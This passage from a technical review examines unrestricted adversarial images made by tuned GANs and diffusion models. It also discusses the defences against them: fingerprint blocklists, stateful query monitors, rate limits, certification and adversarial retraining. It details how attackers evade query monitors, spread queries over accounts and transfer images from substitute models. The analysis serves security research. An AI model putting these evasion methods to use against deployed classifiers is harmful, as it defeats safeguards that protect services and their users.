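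A fault in the generator can have a similar effect. Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021), in *Generative Models for Security*, describe mode collapse, in which a GAN keeps producing a few high-scoring outputs instead of reflecting the variety in its training data. In the extreme case it produces the same image every time, and the defence stops either all of its images or none. Wang and colleagues take their high success rates as a sign that *AT-GAN*'s images are diverse, but a collapsed generator whose one image fooled the classifier would have a success rate of 100%. The distance penalty in their loss is better support for their claim, because it should preserve most of the original generator's variety.

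### Lists of known images

A defender who catches an adversarial image can put it on a list and refuse it the next time. The simplest list stores a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that changes completely if one pixel changes. A list of fingerprints can also catch slightly edited copies, because small edits barely change an image's fingerprint.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) describes one such fingerprint. The method rounds the colour values in steps of 50, writes the image as one row of numbers, and computes a hash of every run of 20 consecutive values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,053 such runs. The fingerprint consists of the 50 largest hashes, which are effectively a random sample of the runs because hashes behave like random numbers. Two images match if they share more than 25 of the 50. Li and colleagues prove that the probability of a match is below one in a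 thousand once 70% of the runs differ. Fewer than 0.1% of ordinary test images matched another one.

A blocklist of perceptual fingerprints catches known images and slightly altered copies of them. A tuned generator makes a new picture from each latent vector, so the new picture has no match on the list. If the generated pictures are as varied as ordinary photographs, the list will block a new one about as often as it blocks a harmless photograph.

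There is little evidence on how varied the generated examples are. Dunn and colleagues checked that ten of their generated digits were not copies of the training data, but they didn't compare the generated digits with one another. If a generator had collapsed, it would produce near-copies of its own earlier output, which a defender could block using a list of earlier examples.

### Watching the queries

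Query monitoring compares images in a similar way, but is meant to catch the attacker during the attack. Black-box attackers can't compute a gradient directly, so they usually send many slightly different versions of one image and watch how the answers change. In Li and colleagues' tests, the median attack needed between several hundred and tens of thousands of queries. *AdvQDet* (2024) calls this reliance on similar images an inherent weakness of such attacks.

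Chen and colleagues built the first monitor of this kind. A neural network converts each query into a list of 256 numbers, so that similar-looking images get similar numbers. The monitor stores the lists for each account's recent queries. When a new query arrives, the monitor finds the 50 most similar stored ones and averages their distances from it. If the average is below a threshold, the service cancels the account and clears its history. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of the training images would trigger it if they arrived in random order.

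Chen and colleagues measured how many times the monitor would catch an attacker before a single adversarial image succeeded, which is also the number of accounts the attacker would lose. The monitor caught an attack that follows the boundary between two classes 288 times in 14,720 queries. It caught NES, an attack that estimates gradients from random samples, 6,377 times in 325,200 queries. Both work out to one detection every 51 queries, the most this design allows, because it needs 50 stored images before it can flag the next. The researchers also disguised the queries by altering each image so that the classifier's output would stay the same but the monitor would rate the image as less similar to the others. The best disguise reduced the count to 97 accounts, and the attack succeeded 76% of the time.

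Losing 97 accounts is a serious obstacle only if accounts are hard to get. Li and colleagues assume they are easy to get. *Blacklight* keeps one store of query fingerprints for all users, so switching accounts doesn't help, and it rejects suspicious queries instead of banning accounts. It usually flagged an attack within seven queries, although the boundary attack took up to 48. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. An attacker could wait for the daily reset of the store after each rejection, but the fastest attack would then take about three years.

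Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) overturned these results in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, using attacks that adapt to the monitor. They raised the success rate from close to 0% against the best defence to almost 100% against each of four monitors, including these two. Later designs look at more than the similarity between two images. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) examines a graph of how past queries relate to one another and reports better results than *Blacklight*.

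*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a monitor that relies on each attack query depending on the answers to earlier ones. As an attack proceeds, the classifier's confidence in the original class tends to drift. The monitor groups similar queries, then tests any group of at least 15 for correlation over time. The paper reports that the monitor also withstands the adaptive attack by Feng and colleagues, which failed because avoiding detection required distorting the images too heavily.

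| Monitor and test | Attack queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | Innocent queries flagged, CIFAR-10 | Attack queries flagged, ImageNet | Innocent queries flagged, ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues' monitor, tested by Li and colleagues | 1.0% to 1.8% | 0.1% by design | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Blacklight*, tested by Li and colleagues | 68.8% to 99.6% | Under 0.1% | 94.9% to 99.9% | Under 0.1% |
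| *Blacklight*, tested by Lee and colleagues | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| *Blacklight* retuned by Lee and colleagues | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Lee and colleagues' monitor | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

The first row makes Chen and colleagues' monitor look worse than it is. A monitor that clears its history after each detection can flag at most one query in 51, or about 2%, but one detection is enough if the service bans the account.

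*Blacklight*'s false alarm rate rose from under 0.1% to 31% because Lee and colleagues used different innocent traffic, which included stills from fixed cameras that look almost identical to one another. These stills made up 2,000 of the 7,000 innocent images, or 29%, so flagging all of them and little else would produce a rate close to 31%. Shuffling the stills may have helped Lee and colleagues' own monitor by hiding gradual changes in a scene, but the monitor raised no false alarms in a separate test with successive stills.

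### A generator tuned offline

An attacker who tunes a generator on a private copy of the classifier sends the defender no queries during tuning. Chen and colleagues say that monitoring can't detect an attack prepared this way. The monitor receives only the finished images, which needn't resemble one another if they come from different latent vectors and show different classes. The correlation test in Lee and colleagues' monitor doesn't help either, because the generator doesn't use the classifier's response to one image when it makes the next.

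This follows from how the monitors work, but their evaluations don't test it directly. All the attacks run by Li and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues searched for an adversarial image close to an original. Even against these attacks, *Blacklight* did worse when the attacker could change the image more. When Li and colleagues raised the largest allowed change from 0.05 to 0.2, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, detection of two of the five attacks fell from 100% to 40%.

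An earlier monitor design that Lee and colleagues describe might do better. It ignores similarity and flags accounts whose queries often leave the classifier almost evenly divided between its top two classes. Dunn and colleagues gave their generator little reward for making a mistake more confident, so some of its images may produce these near-ties. But an attacker could tune the generator for more confident mistakes, or spread the images over many accounts so that none stands out.

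### Prices, limits and accounts

Rate limits and prices apply to every query, however different the images are. Chen and colleagues report that in 2019 Google's image recognition service charged $1.50 per 1,000 queries and let each user send 1,800 a minute. At those rates, 10,000 finished images cost $15 and take less than six minutes to send. If 0.1% of them get through, each success costs about $1.50. With a limit of 100 images a day per account, the attacker would need 100 accounts to send 10,000 in a day, and requiring a phone number or a credit card would make those accounts more expensive.

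The same limits burden an attacker much more if they have to tune the generator through the service. Dunn and colleagues' MNIST tuning used 4.5 million images, about 450,000 of them in steps that involve the target classifier and therefore need a gradient. When the service returns only a class, NES with its default settings spends 200 queries on each gradient estimate, or about 90 million queries in total. These would cost $135,000 and take five weeks at the full rate. A more efficient method might need far fewer queries, but the queries behind each estimate are near-copies of one image, which a monitor could detect. Chen and colleagues estimate that avoiding their monitor raises the price of one perturbation-based adversarial image from about $20 to about $1,500, because the attacker has to keep flushing the stored history with unrelated queries.

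None of this limits the tuning if the classifier is public or the attacker has stolen a copy. An attacker can also train a substitute, a separate classifier for the same task, and tune against that, because adversarial examples that fool one network tend to fool others. Sometimes the attacker trains the substitute on the target's answers. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) notes that researchers have proposed monitors for that too, since some of these copying methods also send very similar queries. Training a substitute on public data sends the target no queries for a monitor to detect.

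Images made against a substitute classifier work less reliably on the real target. Wang and colleagues claim only "moderate transferability" for *AT-GAN*. Chen and colleagues measured transfer for small perturbations on CIFAR-10. The images caused errors in 59% to 74% of cases when any wrong answer would do, and in 19% when the attacker wanted a particular one. Training the target on adversarial examples made against several other networks cut the first rate to between 14% and 16% and the second to 1.0%. The first rate was then hardly higher than the classifier's error rate on clean images, which retraining had raised from 7.8% to 14.6%.

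An attacker with only a substitute model has the most to gain from a large supply, because they can't tell in advance which images will work. If generated images also reached a chosen wrong class 1.0% of the time, and the tries were independent, 300 of them would have a 95% chance of including at least one success. Sending those 300 images would cost 45 cents at the 2019 prices. Services today may charge more or monitor queries more closely, and the pass rates here come from classifiers that the researchers ran themselves.

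### When one image is enough

Speed matters much less to an attacker who has an exact copy of the classifier and its defences and needs only one mistake. This attacker can test images privately and submit only the one that works. The defender receives a single query, which leaves no pattern for a monitor to find and falls within any rate limit. Even latent search and diffusion attacks are fast enough for this. Halving the pass rate from 0.1% to 0.05% doubles the number of images the attacker expects to test, but the extra work happens on the attacker's own computer.

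A defence that makes random choices for each query reduces this certainty, because an image that worked in private may fail when the attacker submits it. The attacker can respond by running each candidate through the copied defence many times and choosing one that nearly always succeeds.

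## Do classifiers hardened against small perturbations withstand generated images?

Hardened classifiers mostly do not withstand generated images if the attacker can compute gradients through the classifier. On MNIST, where this kind of hardening works best, generated digits get past certified and adversarially trained classifiers nearly as easily as past ordinary ones. Hardened classifiers usually do better when the attacker must prepare the images on a different classifier. On ImageNet, one adversarially trained classifier made far fewer mistakes on edited photographs than other defended classifiers, though one attack still fooled it about half the time.

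### Certified classifiers

Song and colleagues attacked two certified MNIST classifiers, one by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang and the other by Wong and Kolter. For each digit, they generated 1,000 images that the classifier under attack got wrong. Five paid workers labelled every image by choosing a digit or "N/A", and the majority vote became the true label. The vote was right for 99.6% of real MNIST digits labelled this way. An attack image counted as a success if the vote matched the digit requested from the generator.

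By this measure, the attack succeeded 86.6% of the time against Raghunathan's classifier and 88.8% against Wong and Kolter's. A perturbation attack with ε = 0.1 could succeed on at most 35.0% and 5.8% of images respectively, because the classifiers were certified robust on the rest. The attack succeeded much less often with generated 1s (48.3% and 57.3%) than with other digits, perhaps because a 1 is a single stroke, so changing it soon turns it into something else.

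The 5.8% and 88.8% are shares of different sets of images, so comparing them makes the generated attack look easier than it is. The 5.8% is a share of ordinary MNIST images. It includes the 1.8% that Wong and Kolter's classifier gets wrong with no attack, and a perturbation attack that starts from any other image may fail. Latent search starts again from a new latent vector until the classifier makes a mistake. The 88.8% is the share of the resulting misclassified images that people read as intended, so it leaves out the failed searches. If a perturbation attacker could also drop every image on which the attack failed, the success rate would be 100%. The experiment does show that an attacker can make thousands of different digit images that people read correctly and a certified classifier gets wrong.

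The majority vote also doesn't show how often the workers disagreed. All five chose the same label for only about half of the attack images, with some variation between datasets. Brown and colleagues' proposed contest requires human judges to be unanimous, and under that rule the success rate would be no higher than about half.

### Why no certificate was broken

A certificate covers one image and the ball of small changes around it. Wong and Kolter's certificates show that changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, cannot alter the classifier's answer on 94.2% of MNIST test images. A generated digit contradicts a certificate only if it lies inside one of these balls, and the generated digits lie far outside them. Song and colleagues say that they have not broken the original defence.

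For the ten digits that Dunn and colleagues checked, the distance of 0.838 to the nearest training image is more than eight times the typical certified radius. The nearest image also differed at 508 of the 784 pixels, while attacks that limit the number of changed pixels typically alter fewer than 40. The gap is smaller in straight-line distance, at 3.28 compared with a typical 1.5. A distance of 0.838 doesn't mean that the digits look strange, because when two people write a 3, one person's stroke will often cover a pixel that the other's leaves blank, and that alone gives a difference close to 1.

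Wider certificates can't solve this problem. A grey image with every pixel at 0.5 lies within 0.5 of every possible image. If a classifier had certificates of radius 0.5 for both a 3 and an 8, it would have to label the grey image as both. Certificates under this norm must therefore stay below 0.5 for any classifier that tells digits apart, so a radius of 0.838 is impossible.

Ordinary perturbation attacks also succeed once they go beyond the certified radius. When Song and colleagues raised ε for PGD to 0.31 against Raghunathan's classifier and to 0.2 against Wong and Kolter's, the attack succeeded 86.0% and 83.5% of the time, respectively. These images looked less natural than the generated ones. When workers saw an attack image beside a real digit, they picked out the perturbed image 92.9% of the time and the generated one 76.8% of the time for Raghunathan's classifier, and 87.6% and 78.2%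 for Wong and Kolter's. Guessing would give 50%, so workers could often tell the generated digits from real ones too. That may not matter to an attacker who only needs people to read the digit correctly.

### Adversarially trained classifiers

Song and colleagues tested adversarially trained classifiers with a harder version of the attack, in which each image had to make the classifier give one particular wrong answer. They made 100 images for every pair of source and target classes. Wang and colleagues ran *AT-GAN* against classifiers trained on PGD examples. The datasets include CelebA, where the task is to classify faces as female or male, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures.

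| Adversarially trained classifier | Error on clean images | Success of perturbation attack | Success of generated images | Did people check the labels? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mądry and colleagues' network, MNIST | 1.6% | 10.4% | 85.2% (latent search) | Yes |
| ResNet, SVHN | 3.7% | 59.9% | 84.2% (latent search) | Yes |
| ResNet, CelebA | 2.7% | 20.5% | 91.1% (latent search) | Yes |
| Model A, MNIST | 0.9% | 5.9% | 91.4% (*AT-GAN*) | No |
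| Model A, Fashion-MNIST | 10.5% | 30.2% | 93.5% (*AT-GAN*) | No |
| ResNet, CelebA | 2.5% | 10.5% | 98.5% (*AT-GAN*) | No |

The 10.4% figure is the best published result for a perturbation attack on that network, and the other perturbation results come from PGD. The SVHN classifier is a poor test of hardening because PGD fooled it more than half the time.

An attack succeeds when an image fools the classifier and keeps its true label. Song and colleagues measured how many misclassified images kept their true label, while Wang and colleagues measured how many images fooled the classifier. If *AT-GAN*'s digits kept their labels 80% of the time, as Dunn and colleagues' did, the 91.4% for Model A would fall to about 73%, still twelve times PGD's rate.

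Wang and colleagues also attacked ordinary versions of the same classifiers, which shows how much the hardening helped. For Model A on MNIST, PGD's success rate fell from 100% against the ordinary version to 5.9% against the hardened one, while *AT-GAN*'s fell only from 98.7% to 91.4%. Latent search's rose from 82.0% to 84.6%. Latent search did better against the hardened version for three of the four architectures on MNIST, but worse for three of the four on Fashion-MNIST. These comparisons rely on unchecked labels, but they show no sign of the protection that PGD training gives against PGD.

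Hardening a classifier may make it more difficult to generate good images. When Dunn and colleagues tuned a generator against a small undefended network, people confirmed the requested digit in 90% of the misclassified images, compared with 80% for Wong and Kolter's certified classifier. Workers who had to find the generated digit among ten images missed it 60% of the time for the undefended network and 50% for the certified one. They would have missed perfect fakes 90% of the time.

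### Why a small latent step can be enough

To explain why their attack works, Song and colleagues extend the linearity argument about pixels to latent vectors. Take a classifier that chooses between two classes according to a score s(x), and suppose the score is almost linear:

s(x) ≈ w · x + b

Here x is the list of n pixel values, w contains one weight per pixel, and b is a constant. An attacker who moves every pixel by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, changes the score by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the average absolute value is about 1, the change is about ε·n.

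For the generator and classifier together, the same approximation gives

s(g(z, y)) ≈ w_g · z + b_g

The same kind of step in z, which has m coordinates, changes the score by about ε·m. With ε = 0.1 and average weights of 1, the change would be 12.8 for the 128 latent coordinates of Dunn and colleagues' generator and 78.4 for the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit. Each latent coordinate can have a larger effect than a pixel, though, because it may alter a whole stroke.

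This also suggests why hardening in pixel space doesn't carry over to generated images. By the chain rule, w_g = Jᵀw, where the matrix J gives the rate at which each pixel changes with each latent coordinate. Adversarial training makes the classifier's score less sensitive to small pixel changes around known images, but it doesn't change J, which is set by the attacker's generator. A small step in z can tilt or thicken a stroke, moving the image well outside the region where training made the classifier stable.

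The argument assumes that the combined function is nearly linear, that z has many coordinates, that the classifier gets every starting image right, and that the generator is perfect. The last assumption matters most. If g(z, y) shows class y for *every* z, then any change in the classifier's answer is a mistake. In the test on certified classifiers, 11% to 13% of the finished images from the real generators did not show class y.

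The attack's success isn't good evidence that the score is linear. If the score were linear, the attacker could compute the best direction once and take a single step. Song and colleagues' search takes at least 100 steps, so it could also succeed against a strongly curved score.

Song and colleagues also suggest a broader cause, covariate shift, in which a classifier is given images from a different distribution than the one it learned from. Standard training doesn't guarantee good performance in that case. Their set-up made some shift likely, because the generators learned from all the available data and the classifiers only from the training portion. For SVHN, the generator learned from about 630,000 images and the classifier from about 73,000. Some of the SVHN errors may involve styles of house number that the classifier had rarely seen.

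### Trying the images on a different classifier

An attacker without access to the target classifier can make images to fool another classifier and hope they also fool the target. Song and colleagues tested this on five other classifiers, using the MNIST images that had fooled Mądry and colleagues' network and whose labels people had confirmed. They also tried images with added noise of up to 0.3 per pixel, which the attack had tuned together with the latent vector.

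| Classifier | Error on clean images | Error on generated images | Error on generated images with noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mądry and colleagues' architecture, ordinary training | 0.5% | 4.9% | 21.7% |
| ResNet, ordinary training | 0.7% | 7.3% | 26.2% |
| ResNet, adversarial training | 0.6% | 6.3% | 15.1% |
| Raghunathan's certified classifier | 4.2% | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Wong and Kolter's certified classifier | 1.8% | 15.7% | 37.0% |

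Every classifier got most of the images right. The three without certificates still classified at least 92.7% of the noise-free images correctly, although their error rates rose about tenfold. The certified classifiers did worst on these images, so certification did not help. The paper's introduction mentions a 35.2-point drop in accuracy for a certified classifier, the largest in the table, but that drop depends on noise three times as large as the changes the certificates cover.

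Dunn and colleagues ran a wider test with five certified classifiers and one undefended one. They made about 20,000 images against each classifier and tested them on the other five. One certified classifier misclassified between 48.0% and 67.8% of the images made against each of the others. It was probably bad at generated digits in general, because it misclassified 48.0% of the images made against the undefended classifier, while each of the other certified classifiers misclassified less than 3% of them. The other five classifiers' error rates on each set of images ranged from 1.3% to 47.6%, with a median of 7.3%.

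Even these modest rates may be too high, because nobody checked the true labels in this test. In the separate check, paid workers judged that about a fifth of the untargeted images made against Wong and Kolter's classifier didn't show the requested digit. Such images could account for much of the disagreement in this test, where all but the one weak classifier disagreed with the requested label on 9.0% to 20.2% of the images made against Wong and Kolter's classifier.

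In Wang and colleagues' experiments, hardening clearly reduced the transfer of *AT-GAN* images. Digits made against Model A fooled an ordinary version of Model C 65.3% of the time, but a PGD-trained version only 17.2% of the time. Both versions get about 1% of clean images wrong. On CelebA, with a different pair of networks, the rates were 63.7% and 17.6%. *AT-GAN* keeps each image near one from the original generator, so some of its effect on the ordinary classifier may come from the kind of small change that PGD training protects against. Latent search lacks that constraint, and its transfer rate fell only from 23.8% to 20.1% on MNIST and rose from 9.6% to 38.8% on CelebA. Keeping the classifier secret therefore helps a defender, but how much depends on the attack as well as on the hardening.

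### Edited photographs on ImageNet

*Enhancing Diffusion-based Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks via Adversary Preferences Alignment* (2025) includes a large comparison of defences on ImageNet. Its attack, APA, tunes a diffusion model to reproduce a real photograph closely, then changes the model's starting noise so that the reproduction misleads a stand-in classifier. The stand-in was ViT-B, a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and processes them together. The other classifiers in the comparison were tested on the finished images, so the attack on them was black-box.

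The table gives error rates on 1,000 photographs before and after three diffusion-based attacks. DiffPGD perturbs the pixels and then passes the result through a diffusion model. ACA is an earlier attack that, like APA, alters the diffusion model's starting noise.

| Classifier | Clean photographs | DiffPGD | ACA | APA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ViT-B (the stand-in) | 8.9% | 95.4% | 87.7% | 98.4% |
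| Ordinary Inception v3 | 4.8% | 40.9% | 58.8% | 74.8% |
| Inception v3 with ensemble adversarial training | 6.8% | 32.1% | 59.8% | 72.5% |
| ResNet-50 trained to rely less on texture | 4.1% | 40.0% | 55.6% | 72.4% |
| Adversarially trained ViT-B | 8.4% | 19.7% | 51.1% | 42.1% |

Ensemble adversarial training trains a classifier on adversarial examples made in advance against other, fixed networks. It barely helped Inception v3 against APA and didn't help against ACA. The adversarially trained ViT-B did much better, with 42.1% error under APA compared with 71% to 76% for the eleven other defences in the study, some of which alter the image before classifying it.

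ACA fooled the adversarially trained ViT-B more often than APA did, although it was weaker against the other defences. This may be because ACA changes the original photograph more, and adversarial training protects best against small changes. Larger changes are also more likely to damage the subject. The success rate counts every misclassified image, even if people would no longer give it the original label, so some of the 51.1% may not be real adversarial examples.

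The 42.1% error rate is not a worst case, because the attacker never used the hardened classifier's gradients. The error rate was 98.4% for the ordinary ViT-B, whose gradients the attacker did use. Attacks have also improved since then. Pan and colleagues report that their reversible diffusion attack outperforms earlier ones on several architectures and defences.

### ImageNet pictures made from scratch

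Hu and colleagues generated pictures from class names, without starting from photographs. They tested six ordinary ImageNet classifiers, including the three they used in turn as the stand-in. For each adversarial picture, they also generated an ordinary picture of the same thing. Their success rate is the share of adversarial pictures that fooled the classifier, counting only those whose ordinary counterpart it classified correctly. This is a sensible way to separate the effect of the attack from the classifier's general difficulty with generated pictures.

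With ViT-B as the stand-in, the attack's success rate averaged 69.7% across the six classifiers, which got 10.9% of the adversarial pictures right. Many ImageNet classes are closely related, so a classifier could fail this test by confusing a great white shark with a tiger shark. Hu and colleagues therefore ran a second test in which the wrong answer had to fall outside a broader category. In that test, the success rate was 55.4% and the classifiers got 28.7% of the pictures right.

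These figures put an upper limit on how well the classifiers did on the ordinary generated pictures. Let E be their accuracy on those pictures and r the success rate. The classifiers get the adversarial version right in at least a share E·(1 − r) of all pairs, so if A is their accuracy on the adversarial pictures,

E ≤ A / (1 − r).

If the six classifiers are about equally accurate, this puts their accuracy on the unattacked pictures at no more than 36% for exact classes and 64% for broad categories, so their error rates were at least 64% and 36%. The attack clearly raised the error rate, but 89.1% on the adversarial pictures is much less impressive compared with 64% than with the few percent that these classifiers get wrong on photographs.

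These were ordinary classifiers, and the hardened ones in the APA comparison were tested only on edited photographs. Neither study therefore shows how well a hardened ImageNet classifier performs on images generated from scratch. The earlier MNIST results suggest that it would perform poorly if the attacker had access to its gradients, but MNIST is a much simpler task.

### Larger models and more computation per answer

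Hu and colleagues also attacked models that learn from both images and text. They made pictures to fool a small version of CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, and asked other models whether each picture showed a police car, an ambulance, a taxi or a school bus. The pictures fooled the small CLIP model 97.5% of the time and two CLIP models of related design 57.5% and 62.5% of the time, but a much larger CLIP model only 27.8% of the time. LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, two vision-language models with about seven billion parameters each, answered wrongly 22.2% and 35.1% of the time.

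The published percentages are consistent with a test of only 40 pairs of pictures. If so, LLaVA got 36 of the ordinary pictures right and Qwen 37, for error rates of 10% and 7.5%, and the attack then fooled LLaVA on 8 of those pictures and Qwen on 13. These samples are too small to show which model is more robust. The results are also weak evidence that size helps, because the larger models differ from the small CLIP model in other ways, and attacks generally transfer less well between dissimilar models. Isolating the effect of size would require attacking each model using its own gradients.

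Pretraining on a lot of data doesn't provide robustness by itself, even against small perturbations. Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025), in *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, tested a vision transformer pretrained on a large version of ImageNet and then adapted to CIFAR-10. It classified 97.88% of clean images correctly, but only 0.27% after 20 steps of PGD. Features from a diffusion model worked better. Their classifier adds noise to an image, passes it through the frozen diffusion network, and trains only a small final layer on the network's internal values. On ImageNet, one version classified 61.9% of clean images correctly and 46.3% after ten steps of PGD, without adversarial training.

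That robustness may be partly an artefact of the tests. On CIFAR-10, one version kept 49.19% accuracy under PGD but only 5% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of attacks. Another scored 56% under AutoAttack and 44.38% under APGD, one of the attacks in that battery. Accuracy under AutoAttack should be no higher than under APGD, because AutoAttack succeeds on an image if any of its attacks does. The random noise in the classifier may have disrupted the evaluation. Yagoda and colleagues also tested only perturbed images, so their results don't show whether a classifier built on a diffusion model would be better at recognising images generated by another diffusion model.

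Using more computation on each answer did not help much in the APA study. One of its defences, DiffPure, runs every image through a diffusion model before classifying it. Its error rate rose from 15.4% on clean photographs to 71.2% under APA. Defended classifiers that skip this step had about the same error rate under APA, except for the adversarially trained ViT-B. Vision-language models could instead use the extra computation to reason about what a picture shows, but Hu and colleagues' comparison doesn't vary how long the models work on an answer.

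## Can a classifier be trained on the generator's own output?

Training a classifier on generated images can work against a generator that never changes, but it has not worked against an attacker who retunes the generator after the classifier is trained. The main evidence for this failure is an MNIST experiment by Dunn and colleagues, in which the attack still succeeded after 30 rounds of retraining. Nobody checked what the images in those rounds showed, so the later results are less certain than the earlier ones.

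### Thirty rounds on MNIST

Dunn and colleagues used the network that Mądry and colleagues had designed for MNIST, and a GAN that already drew good digits. In each round, they tuned the generator against the current classifier for 5,000 steps and used it to make 80,000 images. They added these to the images from earlier rounds and trained the classifier until it classified almost all of its training images correctly. For the next round, they went back to the original GAN and tuned its generator against the newly trained classifier.

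Tuning raised the share of images that fooled the classifier to more than 80% in the first few rounds, and it still did so thirty rounds in.

For comparison, the same network was trained on images from Song and colleagues' latent search, which doesn't change the generator's weights. That attack quickly stopped working. Training used only 19,200 images (300 steps with 64 new images each), whereas 2.4 million images from retuned generators didn't stop the attack that retunes the generator.

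### What the attacker can change

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes ordinary adversarial training as a two-player zero-sum game, in which whatever the attacker gains the defender loses. When the images come from a fixed generator g, the attacker can choose only a step λ in latent space, from some allowed set Λ. The defender then wants the classifier weights θ that minimise

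average over z and y of [ max over λ in Λ of L(f_θ(g(z + λ, y)), y) ]

where L is the classifier's loss. Latent search does respond to the current classifier, because it uses that classifier's gradient. But every image it finds has to be one that g can draw. Dunn and colleagues argue that once a classifier is right throughout the space that the search explores, the search has nothing left to find.

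An attacker who can retune also chooses the generator's weights φ, and the defender has to minimise

max over φ in Φ of [ average over z and y of L(f_θ(g_φ(z, y)), y) ]

where Φ is the set of generators that still draw the class they are asked for. Now the set of possible images can move. If the classifier learns to read every 3 that the original GAN could draw, the attacker can tune the generator to draw a 3 with a different kind of stroke. In both formulas the attacker chooses after seeing θ, which is realistic if the attacker has a copy of the finished classifier.

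Dunn and colleagues suggest that because their generator is unrestricted, it "seems unlikely to 'run out'" of new attacks. This is a conjecture, and the generator's success in every round doesn't prove it. Suppose there are only two attacks, one with thick strokes and one with slanted strokes, and the classifier loses its resistance to one as it learns to resist the other. The attacker could then succeed in every round by alternating between the two.

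Keeping the images from earlier rounds should stop the classifier from forgetting old attacks, but it isn't clear how much it trained on those images. According to the paper's appendix, the classifier went through the whole collection 30 times in each round, in batches of 128, which comes to about 8.7 million training steps over 30 rounds. The main text mentions only hundreds of thousands of steps, which would fit 30 passes through each round's *new* images (about 560,000 steps). If the classifier trained mostly on new images, it may have forgotten some of the old attacks.

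The generator was also less free than "unrestricted" suggests. Every round started from the same GAN and trained it with Adam, which usually changes each weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step. With a learning rate of 0.000005 and 5,000 steps, each weight could move by roughly 0.025, so all 30 generators probably had weights close to those of the original GAN. The region around those weights has one dimension for every weight, so it may still contain more attacks than the classifier could ever learn, but nobody has shown that it does.

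### What the later images showed

Dunn and colleagues' human label checks did not cover the retraining experiment. Wrongly drawn digits may be more common there because the attack rate, the share of tuning steps that reward fooling the classifier, was 0.4 instead of the usual 0.1. The generator therefore had only 1.5 steps to recover its realism for every step spent on fooling the classifier, down from nine. But the generator took 2,000 attack steps instead of about 4,500, so it had less time to drift away from good digits.

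Even so, images of the wrong digit are unlikely to explain the success rate in the early rounds. If 80% of the images fooled the classifier and, as in the check on Wong and Kolter's classifier, a fifth of those showed the wrong digit, 64% of all the images were still genuine successes. That figure would fall to 10% only if seven in every eight of the images that fooled the classifier showed the wrong digit.

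The later rounds are harder to judge because wrongly drawn digits could make up more of the attack's apparent successes as the classifier improves. The attack loss rewards a wrongly drawn digit as much as a real mistake by the classifier, so against a perfect classifier, every apparent success would be a wrongly drawn digit.

*NatADiff* (2025) explains that guiding a diffusion model towards a class with a non-robust classifier typically produces a coherent image that doesn't show the class, although the classifier assigns it to that class. Standard guidance avoids this by using a classifier trained on noisy images, which is a form of adversarial training, and the images then tend to show the class. If the target classifier is robust enough, an attacker who steers towards a wrong class could therefore end up generating an image that actually shows that class. The attack's automatically measured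 success rate might then stay high while its true success rate fell towards zero.

Wrong drawings also damage the training data. If a fifth of the 80,000 images in a round show a digit that doesn't match their label, the classifier trains on 16,000 wrong labels, and it can reach almost 100% accuracy only by memorising most of them. This might also make it easier to fool with properly drawn digits. Dunn and colleagues don't report the classifier's accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits after each round, which would have helped to show whether this happened.

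### What a round costs each side

The attacker's tuning processes 500,000 images per round (5,000 steps of 100 images). If each image needs a forward and a backward pass through both the generator and the discriminator, that makes 2 million passes. The attack steps add 0.4 million passes through the classifier, for a total of about 2.4 million, not counting the discriminator's own training. This total is the same in every round.

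The defender also has to tune a generator to produce the training images, and then train the classifier on them. In the first round, 30 forward and backward passes over 80,000 images make 4.8 million passes, about twice the attacker's total. If the classifier trains on the whole collection, the number of passes per round grows, reaching 144 million in round 30, or 60 times the attacker's total. Training only on the new images would keep it at 4.8 million, but with a greater risk of forgetting. Adding a random sample of the old images might be a good compromise, though Dunn and colleagues didn't test it.

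These ratios are rough, and they assume that the attacker gets the weights of each new classifier. Tuning without them may cost much more.

### Better results against fixed generators

Other experiments have been more favourable to the defender. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, used StyleGAN, a GAN with separate inputs for broad features and fine details. For bedroom pictures, different inputs control the camera's viewpoint, the furniture and the colours. Their attack starts from a random generated image and adjusts these inputs in small steps until the classifier makes a mistake, usually within ten steps.

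Attack images were then added to the training data, but only those that fooled the classifier quickly, because longer searches tend to produce unrealistic pictures. The resulting classifier correctly labelled 78.4% of attack images on LSUN, a set of scene photographs, and 83.6% on high-resolution celebrity faces. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly in both cases. The attack images' intended labels were also accurate. Three workers labelled each of 4,800 LSUN attack images, and the majority vote matched the intended class for 99.2% of them.

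The original classifier's score of 0% on the attack images means little, because each search ran until that classifier was wrong. More importantly, Poursaeed and colleagues don't say whether they searched again against the retrained classifier. If they reused the earlier images, the retrained classifier's 78.4% shows only that it had learned to handle images made to fool the original.

Training classifiers on images from Song and colleagues' attack raised accuracy on those images from 12.8–16.2% to 84.5–86.4%, but lowered accuracy on clean images by more than a percentage point on each dataset. On MNIST, the error rate on clean digits rose from 0.5% to 1.8%.

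Poursaeed and colleagues blame poor image quality, since the search selects images on which the target classifier and the GAN's own classifier disagree. Wrong labels may also have contributed. In Song and colleagues' tests on hardened MNIST classifiers, people rejected the intended label for 11% to 15% of the images. If the images here were similar, a classifier that always agreed with people would have scored only 85% to 89%, so the retrained classifier's 84.5% would be close to the best possible score.

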